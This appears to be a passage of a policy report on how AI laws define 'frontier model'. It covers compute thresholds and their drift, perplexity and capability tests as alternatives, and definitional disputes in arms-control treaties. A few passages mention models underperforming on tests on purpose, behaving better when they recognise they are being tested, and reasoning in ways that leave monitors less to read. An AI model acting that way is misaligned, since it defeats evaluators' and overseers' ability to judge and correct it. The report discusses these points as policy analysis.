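New York has a similar arrangement. From 2028, an office in its Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates" to the act. The act also has a section on rulemaking authority, but a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The office might be able to clarify what a "material modification" is, but it probably could not change the 10^26 threshold.

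### A new label for an old definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order leaves the legal definition unchanged. The administration uses the new term for all AI, including simple programs that already met the definition, and their developers gain no new duties.

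The label can still mislead, because AI companies and researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that would exceed human abilities. A company with a modest product might wrongly assume that an agency notice about "Super Intelligence" covers only far more advanced systems. As long as the notice refers to the existing definition, the company can look up that definition and correct its mistake. If Congress used the term in a statute without defining it, a court would have to choose between the administration's meaning, which covers all AI, and the researchers' meaning, which may not cover any system yet built.

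## How well do compute thresholds mark out the riskiest models?

Training compute was a good proxy for capability in 2023, when European and American officials chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers have since learned to get far more capability out of the same compute, so the thresholds now miss some leading models and include others that have fallen well behind.

### The case for compute

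A developer can tell before training whether a compute threshold will apply to its model, because it has to reserve the chips in advance.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. The chip supplier, the data centre operator and the electricity company would notice a project of that size. A run of 10^25 operations needs a tenth of the chips and costs about $14 million, so many more companies can afford one, and it is easier to hide.

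*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the governor's expert group, accepts the weaknesses of such thresholds but still considers them necessary. It recommends that policymakers first decide what outcome they want, then choose a measure that suits it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models already in use, concludes that training compute works as a first screen for models that may be highly capable, but not as a complete system of regulation. California uses compute as more than a first screen, because officials there can't designate a model that falls below the threshold.

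### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public count of models trained with large amounts of compute. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch estimates the compute by multiplying the two, as in the usual approximation. Otherwise it uses the number of chips and the length of the training run, or test scores if those are unavailable. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP.

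EU officials wanted a threshold that would match the best models of 2024 and 2025. By mid-2025, the threshold they chose covered dozens of models, including the original GPT-4, which newer models had long overtaken.

Some strong models also fell below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues named R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. This figure excludes the later training that taught R1 to reason. The original GPT-4 was above the threshold, though it was clearly weaker than R1.

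Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection extends past trends in the size of training runs and the number of models. Outsiders can't check the 2026 figure precisely because the leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers all training, including the stages after pre-training.

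The word "most" is imprecise. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. The American threshold may still pick out the largest models. But the models below it are not "frontier models" under Senate Bill 53, however well they perform, so the statute did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports when it released them.

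Epoch's projection for 2030 could still turn out to be right, since more companies will be able to afford a run of that size, but it may stop being informative. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, 凤凰网 reports. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and further training. If he is right, legislators who want to use compute might do better to measure a developer's total than the amount used for any one model.

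The same disclosure weakens the argument that dangerous projects are hard to hide. backslashN worries that if a frontier model needs so little compute, international agreements based on monitoring large chip clusters would fail sooner than their designers expected. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows.

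### Why the thresholds drift

The main cause of drift is more efficient training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models that took different tests on a common scale, then separates progress due to more compute from progress due to better software. It finds that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate has held, matching Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, a twentieth of the European threshold.

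Researchers disagree about how quickly the compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that it may fall 60-fold a year. One commenter objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected the estimate to be similar to earlier ones if those models were left out.

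A compute threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months at the sixfold rate, and every two months at the 60-fold rate, to stay at the same level of capability. No legislature amends statutes that often. The European Commission can change the threshold faster through delegated acts, but Parliament and the Council need time to object to each one.

The second cause is smaller models derived from larger ones. A distilled model learns from a larger model's answers instead of raw text, so it can reach a given level of capability with less training. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor California's definition adds the larger model's compute to the distilled model's total.

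One very large model can be used to train hundreds of small ones, many of them weak models that do a single job, such as sorting customer emails. If the large model's compute were added to each small model's total, all of them would count as frontier models. New York's original act avoided this with its $5 million cost test, although that figure would also have become outdated.

Third, a model can use more computation when it answers, by reasoning at length or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. On many reasoning tests, giving a model about 100 times more computation per question raises its score from around 20% to around 80%. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging approach all fail to account for this computation.

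One practical reason to leave the computation used to run a model out of a scope definition is that a developer doesn't know before release how much customers will use. The same model could also be above a threshold for one customer and below it for another. A regulator could instead test the model with a generous allowance of computation, but that would replace the compute threshold with a capability test.

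With the rise of reasoning models, developers also began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one score and finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The timing doesn't show that they caused it, but it suggests that the link between compute and capability shifted within months of officials choosing the thresholds.

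### Raise the number or lower it?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways, and correcting one makes the other worse. As the most advanced models improve, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models that lag behind them, which is a reason to raise it. But developers also need less compute each year to build models that pose the catastrophic risks California's legislators worried about, such as help with biological weapons. Those models stay dangerous however good their competitors become, so the falling compute requirement is a reason to lower the threshold.

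So "updating the threshold" can mean opposite things. Legislators need to decide whether the threshold should track the leading companies or a level of danger before they change it. In 2023 they could postpone that decision because the same few models were both the most advanced and the most worrying.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, 凤凰网 reports. In October the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that uses this threshold and that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run at that threshold costs about $14 million, and will cost less as chips improve, so this is a reasonable worry about a law that relies on compute alone. It is much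 less of a concern if the law also exempts smaller companies, as California's does from most duties.

### Other ways to draw the line

| Definition based on | When a developer knows the answer | What happens over time | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Covers laggards and misses efficient models | Leaving operations out of the count |
| Capability tests | After training | The danger level can stay fixed, but the tests wear out | Underperforming on purpose |
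| Developer's revenue | At the end of each year | Changes slowly | Delaying sales |
| Developer's research spending | At the end of each year | Needs adjusting as costs change | Booking the costs elsewhere |
| Distance from the leading models | After training, if the leaders' results are public | Updates itself | Choosing favourable tests |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But their results go out of date, and Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that many benchmarks are already obsolete. Kaplan considers general capability scores fairly hard to game, because a developer that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie about it. That argument works for skills that customers pay for, such as programming, but works badly for the skills regulators fear most, since hardly any customer would complain if a model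 seemed poor at designing weapons.

Definitions based on a developer's revenue or spending are easy to verify and don't need updating whenever training becomes more efficient. Spending is the better guide to what a company may be about to build, because it comes before sales. But neither measure identifies which of a company's models are dangerous, so a law based on them still needs a second criterion. Without one, it would put the same duties on a company's best model and its spam filter.

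Relative definitions compare a model with the leading models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes models up to one year behind the state of the art. It recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

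The two definitions can give different results when the best models are secret. 凤凰网 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model in November, scored 179.4. If the state of the art includes internal models, a competitor can't tell how far behind it is. The Forum's definition avoids this by comparing models only with those already in wide use.

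### A case where the definitions disagree

We can compare Llama 3.1 405B, as it stands in December 2026, with a hypothetical model from a startup that has no sales. The startup trained its model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and it performs as well as the best models of eight months earlier. In safety tests, the model gives untrained people substantial help with biological weapons.

| Definition | Llama 3.1 405B | Startup's model |
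|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
| Training compute above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered |
| No more than a year behind the leaders | Not covered | Covered |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Probably not covered | Covered |

If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, the European threshold and the revenue test each select the wrong model. The relative definition selects the right one, the startup's, at first. Five months later, if the leaders keep improving, that model will be 13 months behind them and will no longer meet the definition, though it will be just as helpful to a weapon-maker as before.

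The capability test classifies both models correctly, provided someone runs it. A startup below every other threshold has no legal reason to test for biological risks, and the regulator has little reason to check. A law that relies on capability tests therefore needs a criterion that is easier to check to decide who must take them. Compute could serve as that criterion if the threshold were low and crossing it triggered only a duty to test.

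### OpenAI's proposal: perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, even though they help competitors see how its models compare with theirs.

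In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging over a large sample of text gives the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower values of both.

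Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. These would be voluntary caps on what companies build, not definitions of which models a law covers, but a legislature could also use perplexity to define a frontier model.

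Perplexity deals directly with the largest cause of drift. If a better method produces a better model from the same compute, its perplexity falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone for this reason. Perplexity also stays useful for longer than ordinary tests, which run out of hard questions sooner. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which some researchers consider the riskier stage.

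### Anthropic's reply

In return, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that pre-training loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

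| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Compute thresholds do somewhat better here because European and Californian law both count the operations used in reinforcement learning.

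Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about honest changes, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or a different training objective, where it may be unclear whether anyone is gaming the measure.

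Kaplan also expects a cap on pre-training to push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. As evidence, Anthropic released scores from automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four recent models. Lower scores are better, and they fell steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

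This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the best at recognising when it was being tested. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the people and programs monitoring them less to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve at the same time.

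Pachocki had anticipated some of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, the original post lists four difficulties: comparing results across companies, connecting perplexity to tests that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pre-training, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. The published numbers illustrate the first difficulty. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code. Because the companies used different texts, the figures don't show which model predicts better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of texts.

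They support the proposal despite their criticisms, but they prefer other ways of slowing development. Besides gaming, they worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were relaxed or one company broke it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release.

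Some of these objections matter less for a scope definition than for a cap. A developer that crosses a legal threshold has to write reports and run tests, which costs far less than giving up the model, so it has less reason to distort its training to avoid crossing it. But a loss threshold still doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and the final figure still comes too late. A developer can forecast its loss, but it can't measure the final figure until pre-training is finished, when it has already spent most of the money that early notice was supposed to help it plan.

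## What happened when arms treaties defined terms early, late or never?

AI laws are only a few years old, so nobody can tell yet how well their definitions will work over time. Arms control treaties have a longer history. Since 1972 their drafters have defined weapons by purpose, by list and by number, and have sometimes left a disputed word undefined because one side would not have signed otherwise.

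### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It doesn't list specific agents. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The quantity it keeps is evidence of its purpose, because testing a vaccine doesn't require a tonne of anthrax.

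British diplomats proposed wording of this kind in 1969, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Many agents have uses in both medicine and war, so a ban on the materials themselves would have stopped legitimate research. The text also covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". This includes genetically engineered organisms, although biologists had barely begun to splice genes when negotiators agreed the wording. States had not amended the convention by January 2021, when Tuzmukhamedov wrote.

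The purpose criterion works less well for equipment, because a crop sprayer can spread pesticide or anthrax. Switzerland joined the convention on condition that it could decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the United States objected to this. It thought the ban should cover items whose design showed that they could have only the banned use, or that their makers intended them to be capable of it. The ICRC comments that few items would meet these tests.

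The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a massive biological weapons programme anyway. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had taken place at Sverdlovsk, the site of a 1979 anthrax outbreak (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). A tighter definition would not have helped, because the programme was illegal on any reading. Other governments had no way to check, because the convention provides for no inspections.

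### The dispute over lists and thresholds

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol to strengthen it. According to Ward, Russia supported the talks only after the others agreed to put "definitions of terms and objective criteria" on the agenda. The next year Russia proposed to define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". It also wanted a definitive list of dangerous agents, with a threshold quantity for each. A facility holding less than the threshold would be presumed to comply.

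Ward argues that these thresholds would have created "safe harbors", where a state could do weapons work without fear of challenge. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it did not know what the words meant. Ward writes with open hostility to Russia and infers its motives from its negotiating positions. But any state could have used the safe harbors, so the objection to them holds whatever Russia intended.

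In a draft from the late 1990s, the BWC Ad Hoc Group recorded arguments for and against quantity thresholds. Opponents pointed out that the amount justified for peaceful use depends on the holder's work, and that even a small amount can violate the convention if its purpose is hostile. Microbes also multiply, and bacteria that double every half hour would grow from one gram to a kilogram in five hours, so a stock below the threshold in the morning could exceed it by the afternoon. Supporters answered that inspectors can't verify anything without thresholds, that the group's mandate named them explicitly, and that they would leave Article I unchanged.

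States also disagreed about whether they could define the convention's terms without amending it. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) records the view that defining any term in Article I would change the convention outside its own amendment procedure, and the opposing view that inspectors could not work without such definitions.

Each side had a point, because a list can serve two purposes. A gap in a list of what laboratories must report leaves inspectors with less information, but a gap in a list of what the treaty bans makes a weapon legal. The group's draft used lists in its rules on declarations, while the Western objection was to using them to limit the ban.

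The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tabled a compromise in March 2001. It cut the basic definitions from five to three, keeping only those the protocol needed, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001). The United States withdrew its support that July, and the talks collapsed. Definitions were only one of six areas still in dispute in May, alongside export controls and investigations, so disagreement over definitions alone can't explain the collapse.

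Russia has since revived its proposals in a new working group. Littlewood and Lentzos report in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) that most Western members reject any test of compliance based on quantities, because the ban depends on purpose. The group had five negotiating days left in September 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The ban has been in force for more than fifty years with its main terms undefined, and members still have no agreed way to check one another's compliance.

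### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a broad definition with specific lists. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The three lists, called Schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Chlorine is on none of them because industry uses so much of it, but a government that drops it on a town has still used a chemical weapon.

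The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members can change the Schedules through a simplified procedure, but they left them untouched from 1997 until after March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. It was not on any Schedule. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes how the members added it:

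| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the joint proposal; Russia dissociates itself but does not block it |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down the Russian package, because one of its five parts did not meet the criteria |
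| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sends both proposals to the full conference |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the joint proposal and four of Russia's five parts by consensus |
| June 2020 | The additions take effect |

The conference recorded the result in two 2019 OPCW decisions, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains that, under the convention's rules, the change took effect 180 days after the OPCW's head formally notified the members. The OPCW's staff published guidance on the new declarations in January 2020, almost five months before the change took effect, whereas the European Commission gave AI companies 15 days.

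The two sides disagreed about how broadly to define the new entries. Russia's versions of the two families covered seven molecules. The joint proposal covered vastly more, because it let four parts of the molecule vary. There are 879 possible side chains with one to ten carbon atoms, leaving out rings. Two of the four positions can hold any of these or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two positions are interchangeable, so they give 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is

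880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

or about 300 billion molecules. Russia objected that some of them might not be very toxic.

In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. OPCW analysts found that it was not on any Schedule, even though the new entries covered 300 billion molecules. Its structure combined features of two of those entries, one a broad family and the other a single molecule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

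But the poisoning was still a use of a chemical weapon, because Article II's definition does not depend on the lists. The gap meant only that a state holding this chemical did not have to declare it as a scheduled one. The convention's main advantage over a ban that relies on a list alone is that a missing entry weakens inspection without making the weapon legal.

The lists also lag behind what experts suspect. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into novichoks in 2011, but published descriptions contradicted one another and nobody could verify them. States amended the list only after an attack had supplied samples, although they already had the power to do so.

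### The law-enforcement exception

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The drafters wanted police to be able to use tear gas, and they defined riot control agents as chemicals whose effects soon wear off. They did not define "law enforcement", which left it unclear whether police could also use stronger chemicals, such as sedatives.

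In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of a chemical related to the anaesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement. Other governments worried that armies could develop such aerosols while claiming they were for police use, and later use them in war.

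Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until December 2021 to settle part of what the treaty means by "law enforcement". They voted 85 to 10 to adopt an understanding that it does not include the aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The decision dealt with the use that had caused most concern, without reopening the treaty. But it left "law enforcement" undefined and does not cover other ways of delivering these chemicals, and the states that voted against it can still say they never agreed.

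### The "heavy" missile

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement defined neither word. American negotiators had wanted a definition because a larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads, but Soviet negotiators had refused.

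The American delegation therefore issued its own statement that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15%, but that limit was also less precise than it looked. If a silo became 15% deeper and 15% wider, its volume would grow by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

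The Soviet Union then put a new missile, the SS-19, into rebuilt SS-11 silos. The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11 and could carry more than three times the payload. American critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but it had broken only a unilateral American statement that it had never accepted.

The definition of a heavy missile came seven years late, in the SALT II treaty of 1979. It classed a missile as heavy if it exceeded the heaviest light missile in service, which by then was the SS-19. The START I treaty of 1991 set the threshold at a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a payload above 4,350 kilograms, just high enough to keep the SS-19 classed as light. These figures were clear and easy to apply, but negotiators had set them to accommodate a missile that the original limit was supposed to prevent.

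Leaving the term undefined let both governments sign in 1972, and the freeze on launcher numbers did not depend on how the term was defined. Whether the bargain was worthwhile depends on whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a freeze with a definition attached, which nobody can know.

### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May 1972, together with the SALT I agreement. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters such missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

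Negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. In a side document, Agreed Statement D, they agreed that the two sides would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if any appeared, but they did not define that phrase.

American governments had generally read Article V as covering every technology, which meant that neither side could test a laser in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was developing space-based defences, announced that a more permissive reading was legally justified. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. He reasoned that the negotiators would otherwise have had no need for Agreed Statement D. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a space-based laser and would have to consult the Soviet Union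 only before deploying it.

Opponents answered that "currently" introduces examples, not a complete list. The treaty let each side keep a few conventional defences at fixed sites, and they argued that Agreed Statement D stopped either side from putting lasers there instead. Their reading seems better because it gives every provision a purpose, while Sofaer's leaves Article V with no effect on the technologies most likely to go into space.

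Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new interpretation. The administration promised to follow the old one in practice, Congress refused to pay for tests that would have violated it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

The drafters had foreseen the new technology and named a procedure for dealing with it. But they had not said clearly enough what the two sides could do before that procedure produced an agreement, and the 1985 dispute was about that period.

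### The undefined nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and defines neither term. Early in the talks, the nuclear powers wanted to keep very small tests but could not agree on how small. The United States wanted a limit of about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, and France wanted one of more than 100 tonnes. In August 1995 both countries announced that they would accept a ban that permitted no yield, and the other nuclear powers later agreed.

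American negotiators thought a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble, according to the commentary that President Clinton sent to the Senate with the treaty. A technical definition would have reopened the argument about which experiments to allow and revealed something about how weapons laboratories work.

But "zero" needs interpreting too. Laboratories run subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A few atoms still split, so the nuclear energy released is tiny but not zero. The United States interprets the ban as covering only tests that start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and calls this the zero-yield standard.

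In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to that standard, which Russia denied. In October 2025 President Trump called for American tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. Days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly conducting a test with a nuclear yield in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors compliance could not confirm a test from its data.

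These disputes are partly about the missing definition, because a government can run an experiment that others would count as an explosion and still claim to have kept its word. But they are more about detection, since Russia and China both say they accept a complete ban, and a definition would not help anyone detect an explosion too small for seismometers to identify. The treaty is still not in force. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

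### One word in the mine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty based its definition of an anti-personnel mine on a 1996 protocol, which defined it as a mine "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Campaigners and the ICRC feared that a government could keep such mines by claiming they had another main purpose, such as stopping vehicles. The treaty removed "primarily" and kept the rest of the definition.

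The shorter definition could also have covered some anti-vehicle mines, because many have anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to remove it. Negotiators therefore exempted mines with such devices if they were "designed to be detonated" by a vehicle. They also specified that the device must react to tampering or another *intentional* disturbance, so a mine that explodes when someone steps on it by accident would not be exempt.

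States still disagree about whether anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or very sensitive fuses count as anti-personnel mines. Some governments say they do because a person can set them off, and others say they do not because they were designed for use against vehicles. The disagreement affects a small group of weapons. All states agree about ordinary anti-personnel mines, which do most of the harm the treaty was meant to stop.

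The definition did not stop states from leaving the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack. The United States never joined, partly because negotiators refused to exempt anti-personnel mines that it packed with anti-tank mines.

### Agreeing on a ban before defining the weapon

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on impact and later kill civilians. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to banning by the end of 2008 those cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they did not specify which ones met that description.

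Some governments wanted to exempt munitions with a low failure rate. The leading example was the M85, a small explosive with a self-destruct device. Its makers put its failure rate at about 1%, but researchers who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found that around 10% had failed. This made a test based on failure rates hard to defend, because a weapon could pass on a firing range and still leave many unexploded bombs when used in war.

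In Dublin in May 2008, more than 100 states adopted a broad definition with numerical exclusions. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon escapes the ban if it has *all* of these features:

- fewer than ten submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each one
- the ability of each to detect and attack a single target
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism
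- an electronic feature that deactivates it

A German artillery shell with two guided submunitions passes, but an American bomb that releases 40 guided warheads fails, even though those warheads also have self-destruct mechanisms. An inspector can check most of the features from a weapon's design, without waiting to see how it performs in war.

Negotiators settled the definition in 15 months. It helped that the commitment came with a deadline, and that governments had accepted a ban before they knew exactly which of their weapons it would cover. The figures in the definition also suited Germany, France and Sweden, which already had shells that met them. But the largest military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out. Talks are quicker without the states most likely to object, but the resulting treaty doesn't bind those states.

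### The cases compared

| Term | When defined | How precisely | Who can (or could) update it | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents, 1972 | At the start, by purpose | Loosely | Members, by amendment | Whether to add lists and thresholds |
| Toxic chemicals, 1993 | At the start, by purpose, with lists for inspection | Loosely for the ban, precisely for the lists | Members, through a simplified procedure for the lists | How broad the new entries should be |
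| "Law enforcement", 1993 | Partly, in 2021 | One use ruled out | Members, by decision or amendment | Whether police may use sedatives |
| "Heavy" missile, 1972 | In 1979, with figures in 1991 | Precisely, but late | The two governments | Whether the SS-19 was heavy |
| "Other physical principles", 1972 | Never | Not at all | The two governments | Whether a state could test lasers in space |
| "Nuclear explosion", 1996 | Never in the text | Zero yield, by public statements | Members, but any one can block a change | Whether tiny tests break the ban |
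| Anti-personnel mine, 1997 | At the start | Fairly precisely | Two-thirds of members voting | Sensitive anti-vehicle mines |
| Cluster munition, 2008 | 15 months after states agreed on a ban | Precisely, with numbers | Two-thirds of members voting | Which weapons to exclude |

The table can't show how often any approach succeeds. These eight terms are famous largely because people argued about them, and historians seldom write about definitions that caused no trouble. The table also leaves out treaties that nobody signed because the parties could not agree on a term. Adding a case such as the definition of aggression or the talks on autonomous weapons would make late definitions look much slower than the cluster munitions process does.

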